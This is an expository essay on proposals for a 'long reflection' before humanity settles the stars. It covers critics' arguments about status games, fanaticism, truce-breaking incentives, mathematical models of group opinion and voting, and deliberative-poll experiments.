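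People might not reason better if they stopped caring about status. One commenter on Dai's essay argued that status and power motivate most of what people do, and that society depends partly on people's willingness to defer to mediocre institutions. Dai has described concern for status as a major support of human morality. The essay *New Cause Area* proposes steering status games towards better aims, for example by giving more prestige to useful jobs, or else stabilising the games. It leaves open whether anyone can make real progress on so large a problem.

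### False agreement

Kuran's idea of preference falsification explains how a contest for approval can produce agreement that hardly anyone believes in. People who privately dissent weigh the relief of speaking honestly against the penalty for doing so, and the penalty usually falls as more people speak. In a group of ten people who privately favour settling the stars, suppose the first would say so even if nobody else did, the second would speak once one other person had, the third once two had, and so on. All ten would end up speaking. In a second group, where the first person is slightly more cautious and also waits for someone else to begin, nobody would speak. The two groups have almost the same private opinions, but an observer would find unanimous public support for settlement in the first and none in the second.

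People may also enforce an agreement that they privately doubt. A woman who condemns her neighbour for lacking zeal shows her own and puts pressure on everyone else to show theirs. Once they all do, the display no longer separates the committed from the lukewarm, so the most ambitious find a stronger one. Dai tentatively explains recent cultural change in this way. He suggests that social media and a weaker sense of outside threat both encourage people to signal virtue, and that past some point the signalling spirals out of control. He thinks that which virtue they signal is largely an accident of history.

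Dai most fears something like the Cultural Revolution, which Mao Zedong launched in China in 1966. Students formed bands of Red Guards, who humiliated and beat teachers, officials and others they accused of betraying the revolution. Dai's father lived through it and used to tell his son to look out for the next one. Dai once thought it was crazy to worry about that in the West, but he no longer does. If a similar movement took hold during a long reflection, later generations could learn little from the record of the debate, because frightened dissenters would have made the same speeches as true believers.

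### Whether such movements would fade

In an online exchange in 2019, another participant told Dai that moral change is more predictable than he thought. The participant argued that societies tend to turn against slavery, torture and racism as they become richer, and would probably ban meat from animals once artificial meat was cheap and tasty. Another Cultural Revolution might well happen, but its effects would fade and the long-term trends would resume. Dai pointed out that Russia and China had adopted communism when they were extremely poor, which nobody would have predicted from a theory based on wealth. The other participant replied that a few exceptions don't refute a general trend.

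China's history gives this reply some support, since the Cultural Revolution ended soon after Mao died in 1976 and his successors repudiated it within a few years. But Dai was mainly worried about what such a movement could do while it lasted. If it took power during the long reflection, its leaders would be tempted to stop waiting and build a superintelligent AI that would lock in their values permanently, even if haste made a disaster more likely. The older trends would then have no chance to return. The other participant agreed that this was plausible and important.

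Dai added that other new technologies might also keep such movements from fading. He didn't name any, but some candidates are easy to think of. Revolutionary movements have lost force when their founders died, when young people tired of their parents' cause, and when people saw that their neighbours abroad lived better. A drug that kept a dictator alive for centuries would remove the first of these causes. Good enough surveillance would let the authorities find young doubters before they found one another, and under a single world government people would have no other country to compare with their own.

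Even a small chance that such a movement makes its rule permanent adds up over a long enough period, as a small but steady risk of extinction does. If one such movement arose every century and had a 1 per cent chance of making its rule permanent, at least one would probably succeed within 10,000 years. If the chance per century were a hundred times smaller, the total risk would be only about 1 per cent. Nobody has good evidence for either number, because the chance depends on technologies that don't exist yet.

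Dai doubted that a long reflection would ever happen, but thought it might be worth pushing for because he was even more pessimistic about more direct ways of building a safe superintelligent AI. In the 2026 essay, he places his hope in the moral and philosophical progress that humans seem to have made over a very long time. He calls the reasons for this progress mysterious, but it may continue if nobody gains the power to stop it permanently.

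Ord replied to Dai that this is almost exactly how he sees the long reflection. He points to three thousand years of improvement through philosophy, politics, religion and civil society, often at times when very few people were free to think about such things. He would continue that messy process and be cautious about designing a formal one, which might get stuck. They still disagree about what should come first. Dai thinks humanity can't be secure until it has corrected most of its flaws, because before then it might go wrong at any time or end the process early out of overconfidence. Ord would deal with the present dangers first, and he expects later traps to develop slowly enough for people to learn about and avoid them.

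The Cultural Revolution developed quickly. Mao launched it in May 1966, and Red Guards were attacking teachers that summer. But the Communist Party had taken decades to acquire the monopoly on power that made this possible, and people could watch for that kind of slow change during a long reflection.

Another commenter on the essay was less hopeful, arguing that past progress happened because good behaviour has become easier and more visible. Rich people can now pay for services instead of owning slaves, and public figures behave well because they are being filmed. Meanwhile, most people say they oppose cruelty to animals but keep paying for it. If this is right, a longer reflection would improve behaviour mainly where technology or publicity happened to make that easy.

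### Values that resist reflection

David Althaus, a researcher concerned with the risk of extreme future suffering, worries about people whose values would resist reflection from the start. Some have strongly malevolent traits, such as sadism, psychopathy or spite, and a number of them approve of these traits and see empathy as weakness. Others hold fanatical ideologies that forbid questioning, and they treat doubters as evil.

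A fanatic's values often rest on factual beliefs, for instance that a god wants sinners to suffer. If those beliefs are false, his idealised values might be quite mild. But he may never find this out, because he thinks questioning his beliefs is a betrayal. Althaus suspects that some fanatics would use advanced AI to make the world fit their beliefs rather than give them up. A contented sadist, by contrast, need not be wrong about any fact, so full information might leave his wishes unchanged.

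Such people would also make compromise harder. A selfish person who causes suffering as a side effect will usually stop if others offer him more than he would lose by stopping. Someone who values his enemies' suffering for its own sake wants what others most want to prevent, which leaves much less room for a bargain.

It is uncertain how common these values are. In a pilot survey, Althaus found that 22 per cent of religious participants agreed, at least tentatively, that people should create hell to punish sinners if it didn't already exist. This is weak evidence of what they would do if they could build a hell, or what they would think after years of reflection. Althaus believes there is perhaps more than a 1 per cent chance that a totalitarian or fanatical regime will control a significant part of the universe and cause vast suffering there indefinitely. He was responding to Stephen Clare,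 who had put the chance that a totalitarian regime would rule the whole world indefinitely at about 1 in 30,000. The two estimates are for different events, and Althaus says he hasn't thought much about his own.

### Choosing a political order in advance

Some authority would have to keep everyone, not only fanatics, from acting too soon. Stocker argues that humanity could create such an authority only by making the kind of decision the reflection was meant to examine. His main example is nuclear war. People understand the weapons fairly well, so the danger comes mostly from politics, and removing it might require a global government or a single state with a monopoly on nuclear weapons. Either would shape everything afterwards, and later generations might be unable to undo it.

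Stocker finds the same problem in MacAskill's hope that the participants will be far more intelligent than people are now, because whether humans should redesign themselves is one of the main questions they would be there to answer. Stocker also doubts that 500 generations would sacrifice their own interests for descendants more distant from them than the builders of the pyramids are from us. They might if most of them could live to see the result, but extending life that far would be another enormous decision to make in advance.

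Early choices could also bias the later debate about whether those choices were right. Aristotle defended slavery while living in a society that depended on it. Stocker imagines humanity reaching safety by creating and then destroying trillions of conscious AI systems. Philosophers whose centuries of peace depended on this might find it very hard to conclude that it had been a crime.

Ord thinks security requires much less than a world state. In *The Precipice*, he warns that a world government with a single point of control could increase the risk of permanent totalitarianism. He would prefer the fewest binding rules that would stop people in one or two countries from endangering everyone. The Chemical Weapons Convention is one partial precedent. It lets inspectors enter member countries that otherwise govern themselves, but a member can leave on 90 days' notice. Such a loose arrangement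 is easy to reverse, as Stocker wants, but for the same reason it might not last for centuries.

Humanity might not have to remove every trap before it starts reflecting, either. Ord concedes that this order is a simplification. If humanity had to make one or two fateful choices early, it could still benefit from thinking carefully about the rest.

### The race to break the truce

Stocker's other main worry is the selfish reward for settling the stars before the debate is over. He compares moving early to the Allies' decision to develop nuclear weapons, despite the danger to humanity, so that the Axis powers would not be the only ones to have them. The more a group expects someone else to break the reflection, the less it gains by waiting, and the more likely it is to break the reflection itself. Stocker concludes that once people understood this, everyone would know the reflection had no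 chance of being completed.

Suppose waiting is worth 60 to a faction if all the others keep the truce and nothing if any of them breaks it, while moving first is worth 50. The faction will wait only if it is at least 83 per cent sure that all the others will keep the truce, because 50 is about 83 per cent of 60. If there are nine others and they decide independently, each must be about 98 per cent likely to keep it, because 0.98 to the ninth power is roughly 0.83.

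A small loss of trust is enough to break this truce. If each faction is only 97 per cent likely to wait, the chance that all nine others wait falls to 76 per cent. Waiting is then worth about 46 and moving first is worth 50, so every faction does better by moving, although all ten would have been better off if everyone had waited. But failure is not inevitable, contrary to what Stocker supposes. A faction that fully trusts the others has no reason to move, because waiting is then worth 60. The truce would be certain to fail only if moving first were worth more than a completed reflection. If moving first were worth 70, for example, a faction would break the truce even if it were certain that nobody else would.

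A longer truce is also harder to keep. For nine factions to have an 83 per cent chance of keeping a truce for 10,000 years, each could have no more than about a 1 in 5,000 chance of breaking it in any given century. If the truce had to last only one century, a 1 in 50 chance would be low enough.

Stocker expects that only authoritarian institutions could stop people from pursuing their own interests in this way. But partial enforcement can also help a great deal. Suppose a joint police force catches half of those who try to move first and leaves them with nothing. Trying is then worth 25 on average, so a faction will wait if it thinks there is at least a 42 per cent chance that all the others will wait. Each of the nine others now needs to be only about 91 per cent likely to wait. But factions would have reason to fight for control of the police force, because a faction that controlled it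 could break the truce without fear of being caught.

### Hanson on world government and permanent stasis

Hanson, the economist who wrote about status in secure societies, is also one of the proposal's harshest critics. In his view, irreversible change usually happens when many people make small choices that influence one another. Within a few decades, the combined effects are so broad and deep that they are extremely hard to reverse. For example, cities were reorganised around the car without any single decision to do so, and no large country could now easily go back to the streets of 1900. To prevent changes like this for centuries, an authority would have to interfere with much of ordinary life. Hanson argues that this would take far stronger coordination than preventing a nuclear war or a pandemic, and would amount to world government.

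He also expects the stasis to change people's values. People who had known only a static world of debate might come to see it as proper, even ideal. If ending the period required a strong consensus, such as 90 per cent support, just over a tenth of humanity could then prevent it from ever ending. A bare majority rule would remove this veto, but it would also let a movement of the kind Dai fears end the reflection when the movement was most popular. Stocker also wonders why people who had enjoyed a shared philosophical project for 10,000 years would want to stop.

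Ord calls Hanson's target a straw man, saying in his reply to Dai that neither he nor MacAskill proposed banning all new technologies until the reflection was over. They would delay only radical steps, such as building superintelligent AI or spreading humanity throughout the galaxy, until people had found that the risk was low or unavoidable, or had found a safer way. This would need much less policing than Hanson describes, though keeping every country from building superintelligent AI could still be a very large task. Part of Hanson's argument also still applies, because even without radical steps, many small changes could carry humanity somewhere that nobody had chosen and from which it could not easily return.

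Readers of Hanson's critique discussed other replies on an online forum. One suggested allowing changes that are extremely hard to reverse but reversible in principle, and strictly forbidding only those that are irreversible even in principle. But with enough money and cooperation, people could undo almost anything short of extinction, so this rule would forbid very little.

Others doubted that stasis is as unnatural as Hanson thinks. Technology hardly changed for most of humanity's past, and many political movements today want to slow or reverse change. If these critics are right, a long pause is more feasible than he supposes, but a permanent one is also more feasible.

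Some readers thought that even an endless reflection would be better than extinction, or than a future in which economic competition had destroyed most of what people now value. Hanson disagrees. His book *The Age of Em* describes a society of computer copies of human brains that compete hard for work, and he told these readers he would prefer even an unregulated version of that society to an eternal reflection. Predicting how the reflection would go could not settle this part of the dispute, because the two sides want different futures.

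### Would stagnation damage moral thinking?

One critic of MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* argues that the restrictions would make people worse at reflecting. Competition has always punished some errors. A tribe that misunderstands the animals it hunts goes hungry, and a firm that misunderstands its customers loses money. In a society with no wars, little growth and no frontier, ideas could more easily spread because they were fun to believe, they made believers look good, or believers shunned nonbelievers. The critic thinks dogma has become more entrenched in universities, where careers depend on colleagues' opinions, than in businesses, which eventually have to make a profit.

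Hunting and trade mostly test beliefs about facts, though, and the proposal is about values. Conquest is an even worse test, because an army can win with any values that make it fight well. The critic replies that reasoning about the physical world teaches habits useful in ethics, such as following a chain of logic and being open to new arguments. This is plausible but hard to check. The critic cites Japan as a warning, since it largely closed itself to foreigners from the 17th century to the 19th and made no great advance as a result. But Japan's rulers closed the country partly to protect their own power, so it is a poor model for a society that wants to debate everything.

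The critic's economic argument is more convincing. When an economy grows, most people can become better off without taking anything from others. When growth stops, one group can gain only if another loses, so people put more effort into fighting politically over what already exists. They start from the conclusion that they deserve more, then use moral arguments to press their claim.

MacAskill doesn't clearly rule out growth during the reflection, and a ban on interstellar settlement would leave plenty of room for it at first. Energy use could rise by 2 per cent a year for about 1,500 years before it equalled the Sun's total output. But over 10,000 years, growth at that rate would multiply the economy by about 10⁸⁶, roughly a million times the usual estimate of the number of atoms in the observable universe. Humanity couldn't sustain that even if it settled every star it could reach. So if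 politics without growth becomes a fight over shares, a 10,000-year reflection would face that fight whether or not anyone left the solar system.

MacAskill suggests that fairly free migration could provide some of the missing contact with reality, because people's choice of where to live is evidence about which societies are better. The critic objects that a society can make itself attractive at the expense of others. A society that raised no children could offer adults an easy life and maintain its population with immigrants from societies that did. MacAskill also wants to prevent any one culture from becoming able to conquer the rest, possibly by limiting each country's population. Once a popular country reached its limit, it would have to turn people away, and migration would no longer show where people wanted to live.

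The critic would prefer moral inquiry to continue alongside economic growth and the settlement of space. This would keep the pressures the critic values, but it would give up the main benefit of waiting, since nobody could recall the settlers if people later concluded that settlement had been a mistake.

### A shorter or partial pause

A shorter or narrower pause would reduce many of these difficulties. Hanson allows that humanity might slow change in a few areas for a limited time to think about especially important choices. One participant in the forum discussion asked whether a moratorium on the most powerful AI, lasting some decades until governments reached some consensus, would count as a long reflection. Medicine would keep improving and poverty would keep falling during such a moratorium, so most people would have less reason to resist it.

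Some technologies are also much easier to delay than others. Another participant gave the example of a treatment that stops ageing. It might change society irreversibly, but governments could hardly withhold it for a thousand years of reflection while people died. A technology is easier to delay if it is expensive and offers little to anyone now alive. Interstellar settlement fits that description fairly well, because those who paid for the ships would probably never see a return, whereas the builders of superintelligent AI might expect to gain wealth and power within their own lifetimes.

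Stocker thinks the best reply to his own argument is that a computer might complete the reflection very quickly. On the estimate he uses, all the humans who have ever lived have performed about 10³⁶ mental operations, and a computer the size of a planet could perform 10⁴² every second, so it could match the history of human thought in a millionth of a second. If moral philosophy is only a matter of computation, which Stocker doubts, the answer might arrive within days and nobody would need to keep a truce for centuries. But humanity could still make a disastrous choice while building the computer. The builders would also have to decide which moral assumptions to start from, and factions would have good reason to fight over that decision.

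A short pause on a few technologies would give people time to settle some factual disputes, such as whether distant colonies would be likely to go to war. It would do much less about the flaws on Dai's list, many of which have lasted for thousands of years. Governments could renew the pause, and if it expired unless they voted to renew it, no minority could use Hanson's veto to prolong it for ever. But each vote would give impatient factions a new chance to end the pause, and a faction that expected to lose the next vote would have a reason to break the truce beforehand.

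## Mathematical models of how groups reach agreement or stay divided

Even if every faction kept the truce, nobody argued for status, and people listened honestly to one another for 10,000 years, whether they agreed would depend partly on how they responded to each other's opinions. Researchers have studied this with several mathematical models. In a model, they can also change the right answer, rerun the discussion and see whether the group's conclusion changes, which is impossible in real life. The people in these models are far simpler than real ones, so the results show how a discussion could succeed or fail, but not how likely either outcome is.

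### Agreement by averaging

In 1974, the statistician Morris DeGroot described a group whose members repeatedly average their opinions. Each opinion is a number, such as the share of the galaxy that humanity should settle. In every round, each person adopts a weighted average of everyone's opinions, including their own. The weights represent trust and never change.

Suppose A gives a weight of 0.8 to her own opinion and 0.1 each to those of B and C. B gives 0.4 to A, 0.5 to himself and 0.1 to C. C gives 0.4 to A, 0.1 to B and 0.5 to herself. Suppose also that the correct answer is 1, meaning that humanity should settle the whole galaxy. B and C start at 1, and A starts at 0. After one round, A is at 0.2 and the others are at 0.6. After two rounds, A is at 0.28 and the others are at 0.44. The gap between A and the others shrinks by 60 per cent every round, and all three opinions converge to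 1/3.

A's first opinion makes up 2/3 of the final one, and B's and C's make up 1/6 each. These shares are their long-run influence. A person's influence is the sum of everyone's influence, each multiplied by the trust they place in that person. For A, this gives 0.8 × 2/3 + 0.4 × 1/6 + 0.4 × 1/6 = 2/3. So people have influence when influential people trust them, and A gains a lot of influence by trusting herself.

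The three all end up at 1/3, but a simple average of their first opinions would have been 2/3, which is half as far from the truth. If A had been right and the others wrong, they would have agreed on 2/3. The process doesn't reliably lead the group to the truth, because its outcome depends on who holds the correct view.

Agreement of this kind requires only two conditions, which Golub and Jackson (2010) explain in *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds*. There must be a chain of trust from every person to every other, and opinions must not cycle in a repeating pattern. Two people who each adopted the other's opinion outright would swap views for ever, but they would come to agree if either gave some weight to her own. Golub and Jackson add that the same equations can describe people who copy their neighbours' behaviour because of pressure to conform. The mathematics alone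 therefore can't show whether people's opinions have converged or they are only conforming.

### When averaging finds the truth

Golub and Jackson also asked when a very large society of this kind would reach the right answer. They assumed that each person's first opinion is the truth plus a random error, and that these errors are independent and average out to zero. An equal average of all the first opinions would then be extremely close to the truth. The society itself gets that close only if the influence of its most influential member shrinks towards zero as the society grows.

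For example, suppose 10 billion people admire one moral leader. Each follower gives half the weight to his own opinion and half to hers, while she listens equally to everyone, including herself. Her first opinion ends up with about 1/3 of the weight in the final consensus, and would still have about 1/3 if she had ten times as many followers. The followers' errors cancel out, but her error keeps that weight. If everyone's first opinion is equally reliable, the consensus of all 10 billion is only as accurate as an equal average of nine people's opinions. She has this much influence even though she listens to everybody and nobody suffers for disagreeing with her.

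A small group can have the same effect as a single leader. *Spectral Methods in Microeconomics* (2025) describes the general obstacle to reaching the truth as a group that keeps a significant influence on everyone else, however large the society becomes. Golub and Jackson found that how quickly a society agrees is unrelated to whether it reaches the truth, so the speed of agreement can't be used to detect this problem.

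Equal influence would not correct an error that people share, because averaging cancels only errors that point in different directions. *(Failure of the) Wisdom of the crowds in an endogenous opinion dynamics* (2013) shows that a group may end up arbitrarily far from the truth as the number of biased members grows. However, according to *Finite-time influence systems and the Wisdom of Crowd effect* (2019), Jadbabaie and colleagues found that a constant supply of new information can overcome any one person's influence, provided people are well enough connected. Moral inquiry may have no such supply, if MacAskill is right that acting on a false moral belief produces no evidence that it is false.

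### People who listen only to similar views

In DeGroot's model, people keep listening to each other however far apart their views are. Hegselmann and Krause, in *Opinion Dynamics and Bounded Confidence* (2002), modeled people who ignore any opinion more than a fixed distance, or tolerance, from their own. In each round, everyone moves to the plain average of the opinions within their tolerance.

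Suppose six people hold opinions at 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, and in each round everyone moves to the average of all opinions within a tolerance of 0.25 of their own. The first three influence only one another, as do the last three, because the gap between 0.3 and 0.7 exceeds the tolerance. After one round, three people are at 0.2 and three are at 0.8, and they stay there forever.

With a tolerance of 0.45, the people at 0.3 and 0.7 can hear each other. They move slightly towards the centre, to 0.325 and 0.675, and gradually bring the others within reach. After four rounds, all six are at 0.5. If these two moderates left before the discussion began, the other four would settle at 0.15 and 0.85, even with the higher tolerance.

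Hegselmann and Krause ran simulations with 625 random opinions between 0 and 1. In one set of examples, a tolerance of 0.01 left 38 separate opinions, 0.15 left two groups, and 0.25 produced a consensus. Opinions settled in fewer than 15 rounds in all three cases. At intermediate tolerances, the population can split even if it starts with people at every point on the scale. Those at the extremes have neighbours on only one side, so they move inwards and form clusters. The clusters draw people away from the centre until the gap there is wider than anyone's tolerance.

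People may also be more willing to listen to views on one side of their own than on the other. In the simulations, this moves the consensus towards the favoured side. A society that considered restraint respectable and expansion greedy could therefore drift towards banning settlement without hearing any new argument for a ban.

Hegselmann and Krause also consider people whose positions harden over time. Suppose A never changes her mind, and B gives A's opinion a weight of 1/2 in round two, 1/3 in round three, 1/4 in round four, and so on. After 100 rounds, the gap between them is a hundredth of its original size, and it keeps shrinking toward zero. If B's weights are instead 1/4, 1/9, 1/16, and so on, more than half the gap always remains, even though B never completely stops listening to A.

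More time is therefore not enough to guarantee agreement or truth. In DeGroot's model, A, B and C come very close to 1/3 within a few rounds, and further rounds barely change their views. The camps at 0.2 and 0.8 would stay apart however long they had. Extra time helps only if something continues to change people's minds, such as new evidence or a greater willingness to listen.

Some people may never fully give up their first opinion. Hegselmann and Krause describe an example from the sociologists Friedkin and Johnsen, in which four people start at 25, 25, 75 and 85 on a scale of opinion. The third listens to nobody, while the others listen but remain partly attached to their starting opinions. They finish at 60, 60, 75 and 75. Without those attachments, all four would have finished at 75. Sobel's personal ideals, such as the would-be settler's wish to remain an explorer, could act as attachments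 of this kind.

### A signal of the truth

Under all of these rules, the truth has no direct effect on the discussion. Hegselmann and Krause's *Truth and Cognitive Division of Labour* (2006) extends their earlier model by letting some people receive a signal of the truth. Each person's new opinion is αT + (1 − α)M, where T is the true answer, M is the average of the opinions within her tolerance, and α is the strength of the signal she receives, which is zero if she receives none.

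Suppose the two camps have settled at 0.2 and 0.8, the truth is 1, and everyone now receives a signal with an α of 0.1. Each round, both camps move a tenth of the remaining distance to the truth. After nine rounds, the gap between them is less than 0.25, so they can influence each other again, and they continue together towards 1. If only the upper camp receives the signal, it moves towards 1 while the lower camp stays at 0.2 permanently.

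Hegselmann and Krause prove that, under fairly weak conditions, a whole group will reach the truth if every member is even slightly inclined towards it. Under stricter conditions, a single truth seeker may be enough to lead everyone to the truth. *On the Hegselmann-Krause conjecture in opinion dynamics* (Kurz and Rambau, 2014) gives an elementary proof that all truth seekers will reach the truth if people give each other's opinions at least some minimum weight, but this doesn't guarantee that the truth seekers will bring the others with them.

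*A computer simulation of the argument from disagreement* (Gustafsson and Peterson, 2010) uses this model to argue against moral realism. In the simulation, opinions about a practice such as abortion ranged from total condemnation to the highest praise. Gustafsson and Peterson added moral authorities who come and go, sudden political shifts and random changes of mind. Each person also gave her own view several hundred times as much weight as another person's. Without moral facts, the simulated people still disagreed after 1,000 rounds. With even a weak and constant pull from moral facts, they soon agreed. If each round stands for a month, and the facts are as influential as a single authority, people should have agreed about abortion within a few years. Gustafsson and Peterson conclude that lasting disagreement gives some reason to think that moral facts don't exist or don't affect what people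 believe.

But these models assume that moral facts pull steadily on everyone's opinions, however badly people reason. A moral realist might say that these facts influence only people who think carefully and in good conditions, and that such people have always been rare. The long reflection is meant to make them more common.

The result also depends on the model. Vallinder and Olsson (2013), in *Do computer simulations support the Argument from Disagreement?*, used Laputa, a program in which people investigate a claim, exchange arguments and learn whom to trust. They found considerably less support for Gustafsson and Peterson's conclusion. In Laputa, a person trusts a source less after it gives her a message she didn't expect. If she already distrusts the source, a message against her view makes her more confident in that view. Someone with the right answer can therefore lose the trust of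 people who hold the wrong one.

Access to the truth can matter more than the number of people looking for it. *Opinion dynamics of social learning with a conflicting source* finds that extra truth seekers have little effect when access is more restricted. People may also interpret the same evidence by different methods. De Langhe (2013) extended the Hegselmann–Krause model to cover this and found that agreement became weaker evidence of the truth. MacAskill wants to leave the method of moral inquiry open, so a long reflection would probably begin with several methods.

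### Truth-seekers who distrust one another

A group can divide permanently even if all its members have the same values and see the same evidence. *Scientific Polarization* (O'Connor and Weatherall, 2017) models groups of 2 to 20 scientists who choose between two treatments, A and B. Everyone knows that A works half the time, so only trials of B provide new information. B is slightly better, but the scientists don't know whether it is better or worse. Each scientist uses whichever treatment they think is better, shares the results with the whole group and adjusts their beliefs based on everyone's results.

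If the scientists trust all the results equally, they eventually agree, usually on the better treatment, B, but sometimes on A. O'Connor and Weatherall then made each scientist discount a colleague's results more the further apart their beliefs were. Across all the settings they tried, 50 per cent of runs ended in permanent division, 40 per cent in agreement on the better treatment and 10 per cent on the worse one. They warn against taking the exact figures too seriously, because these depend on the settings.

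In one of their examples, one scientist thinks B has a 60 per cent chance of being better than A, and a second thinks it has a 30 per cent chance. The first tries B with good results, and the two estimates rise to 88 and 45 per cent. Both have moved towards the truth, but the gap has grown from 30 to 43 points because the second scientist partly discounted the evidence. She will trust the next result even less. Once the gap is wide enough, she may ignore her colleague completely while still preferring A, from which she can learn nothing.

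If distrust never becomes complete, the group always agrees in the end, but agreement typically takes two or three times as long. Extra centuries would therefore help a society of this kind, but not one in which people had stopped learning from their opponents. Disagreement gets worse if people treat an opponent's evidence as a reason to believe the opposite, because sceptics of the better treatment then grow more certain that it is worse. *Conformity in Scientific Networks* (2018) finds that conformity can also produce lasting division, although its results vary with the model's settings and show only that this is possible.

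These scientists can miss the truth permanently because they have to try the better treatment to learn about it, whereas Hegselmann and Krause's truth seekers are drawn toward the truth whatever they do. Moral learning may resemble the scientists' problem if people can judge a way of life only by living it. Someone who thinks exhilaration is worthless will avoid it, and so never have the experience that might change her mind.

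O'Connor and Weatherall suggest that neutral reviewers might help, because each side could trust someone whose beliefs are closer to its own than its opponents' are. They don't recommend trusting everyone, because some sources mislead deliberately, as tobacco companies did about smoking. Scientists could instead become wary of sources whose results persistently differ from most others. This wariness would work less well in ethics, because people would also learn to ignore a lone reformer who was right.

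### Ideal reasoners

The game theorist Robert Aumann proved a much more hopeful result in *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976). If two people update their beliefs perfectly by the rules of probability, have the same prior, and their current probabilities for some claim are common knowledge, then those probabilities must be equal. A prior is the probability someone gives a claim before seeing the evidence. A fact is common knowledge if both people know it, both know that they both know it, and so on without end.

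Suppose Ada and Ben both start with a 50 per cent probability that distant colonies would go to war. Ada then finds evidence that is four times as likely if they would as if they wouldn't, and moves to 80 per cent. Ben finds independent evidence that is twice as likely if they wouldn't, and moves to 33 per cent. When they exchange figures, each can work out how strong the other's evidence is. Together, the two pieces of evidence favour war by two to one, so both move to 67 per cent. Averaging their figures would have given about 57 per cent.

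Without a shared prior, Ada and Ben could go on disagreeing even if neither made a logical error or missed any evidence. If Ada had started at 80 per cent and Ben at 20, the same combined evidence would take Ada to 89 per cent and Ben to 33.

Aumann's theorem also doesn't cover differences in values, such as a dispute over whether a galaxy full of people would be worth a known risk of war. A moral realist could treat "untouched worlds matter more than extra people" as a claim with a probability. The theorem would then apply, but only if both sides started with the same probability for that claim. It wouldn't apply to the two sisters who came to different values after hearing the same arguments in different orders, because it assumes perfect updating, which gives the same result in any order.

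### Majorities and shared mistakes

People who never agree can still vote. In 1785, the French mathematician Condorcet gave an argument, now known as the jury theorem, for trusting large majorities. Suppose 101 people vote on a question with one correct answer, and each independently has a 55 per cent chance of being right. The majority will be right about 84 per cent of the time, and with 1,001 voters, more than 99.9 per cent of the time.

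When voters are slightly worse than a coin toss, the same arithmetic makes the majority less reliable than a single voter. If each of the 101 is right 45 per cent of the time, the majority is right only about 16 per cent of the time, and adding voters lowers that figure further. On moral questions, nobody knows whether people are right more or less than half the time. Most of Kant's contemporaries were wrong about race and about women, and a larger vote among them would have produced the same wrong answers.

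Shared mistakes also limit how accurate a majority can be, however many people vote. Suppose each person is right 70 per cent of the time on seven questions out of ten, but a common prejudice leaves each person right only 20 per cent of the time on the other three. Each voter is still right 55 per cent of the time overall. But a majority of 101 voters will get nearly all of the first group of questions right and nearly all of the second group wrong, so it will be right only about 70 per cent of the time, and adding more voters would not improve on that.

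Discussion makes each voter more reliable if it exposes bad arguments, but it also makes voters' errors less independent. In the extreme case, everyone copies the same adviser, and the majority is exactly as reliable as that adviser.

### Majorities that go in circles

Condorcet also found that majority voting may not produce a stable decision. Suppose humanity has three options, which are to settle the stars now, wait a thousand years, or ban settlement permanently. Three equally large groups rank them differently:

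| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expansionists | Settle now | Wait | Ban |
| Cautious | Wait | Ban | Settle now |
| Preservationists | Ban | Settle now | Wait |

The preservationists prefer immediate settlement to waiting because they think a thousand years of preparation would lead to an arms race. Two of the three groups prefer settling now to waiting, two prefer waiting to a ban, and two prefer a ban to settling now, so whichever policy is law, a majority would prefer one of the others.

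In such a cycle, whoever controls the order of voting can control the outcome. A chair who wanted to settle now would first hold a vote between waiting and a ban, which waiting would win, and then a vote between waiting and settling now, which settling now would win. A chair who wanted a ban could get one by starting with the choice between settling now and waiting. This requires no lies or threats, and it could happen after a debate of any length.

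Cycles disappear if everyone's preferences are single-peaked, meaning that the options can be arranged in a line so that each person likes the options on either side of their favourite less the further away they are. The natural line here runs from settling now, through waiting, to a ban. The preservationists break the pattern because they put the middle option last. Suppose discussion convinces them that there would be no arms race, so that waiting becomes their second choice. Waiting then beats both alternatives by two groups to one, although no group has changed its favourite.

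The Scottish economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that, with single-peaked preferences and an odd number of voters, the middle voter's favourite option beats every other. This can happen even if people hold different values, as long as they see the options as lying along the same line, which is close to a meta-consensus. No majority wants to overturn the resulting compromise, at least until preferences change. But the middle voter may be wrong, and the guarantee generally fails when people vote on several issues together. If they had to decide both how far to settle and who would govern the colonies, cycles could return.

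### Strategy, generations and new questions

In most of these models, people honestly report what they think, but anyone who understood the rules would have reason not to. If A stopped listening to B and C in DeGroot's example, all three would end up at her opinion of 0 instead of 1/3. In the bounded-confidence model, a faction could gain by stating a view just inside its opponents' tolerance, then changing it as they moved. The same incentives make the truce hard to keep, but here a faction could act on them using only words instead of ships.

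The models also usually follow one fixed group of people, whereas a reflection lasting 10,000 years would span about 400 generations. *Network Structure and Naive Sequential Learning* (2017) studies people who learn one after another and don't properly account for how much their predecessors copied each other. The earliest people in the sequence have too much influence on later beliefs. The people who began a long reflection could likewise shape its outcome long after their deaths.

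The founders' influence would fade if later generations thought for themselves. Suppose each generation gives 95 per cent of the weight to the view it inherits and 5 per cent to a fresh judgement. After 100 generations, the founders' opinion accounts for about 0.6 per cent of the current view. But if all the fresh judgements share a bias, that bias replaces the founders' error.

The questions under discussion would also change over a long reflection. Noah Friedkin, who helped develop the model of people attached to their first opinions, has studied groups that discuss a series of issues. In a report from UC Santa Barbara, he says that people who know a subject well are hard to sway, while those who don't may follow someone who only sounds authoritative, and that charisma or rank may count for more than expertise. So someone who earned trust by being right about the risk of war could keep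 her influence when the debate turned to which experiences are worth having, even if she knew no more about that than anyone else.

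## Experiments with deliberating groups

Experiments with real groups can show how people respond to their opponents' best arguments and whether a well-run discussion changes their minds, whereas in mathematical models the researcher sets the rules people follow. Most experiments deal with public policy and last a few days at most. Their results vary a great deal with who takes part and how the organisers run the discussion.

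### A weekend across party lines

In September 2019, a team that included the Stanford political scientists James Fishkin and Larry Diamond brought 526 registered American voters to Dallas for a long weekend. The event, America in One Room, used a format Fishkin devised called the Deliberative Poll. A random sample of the public answers a questionnaire, discusses the issues in good conditions, and then answers the same questionnaire again.

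*Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment in which participants received papers giving the strongest arguments for and against 47 policies on immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy. Experts and advisers with opposing views had checked the papers for balance. Participants discussed the arguments in groups of about 13, each with a trained moderator, and chose questions for panels of experts who disagreed with one another. They could also send factual questions to neutral checkers. Nobody had to vote in public or help reach a group decision. At the end, 523 people privately rated each policy from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour). A comparison group of 844 people answered the same questions without the papers or the discussions.

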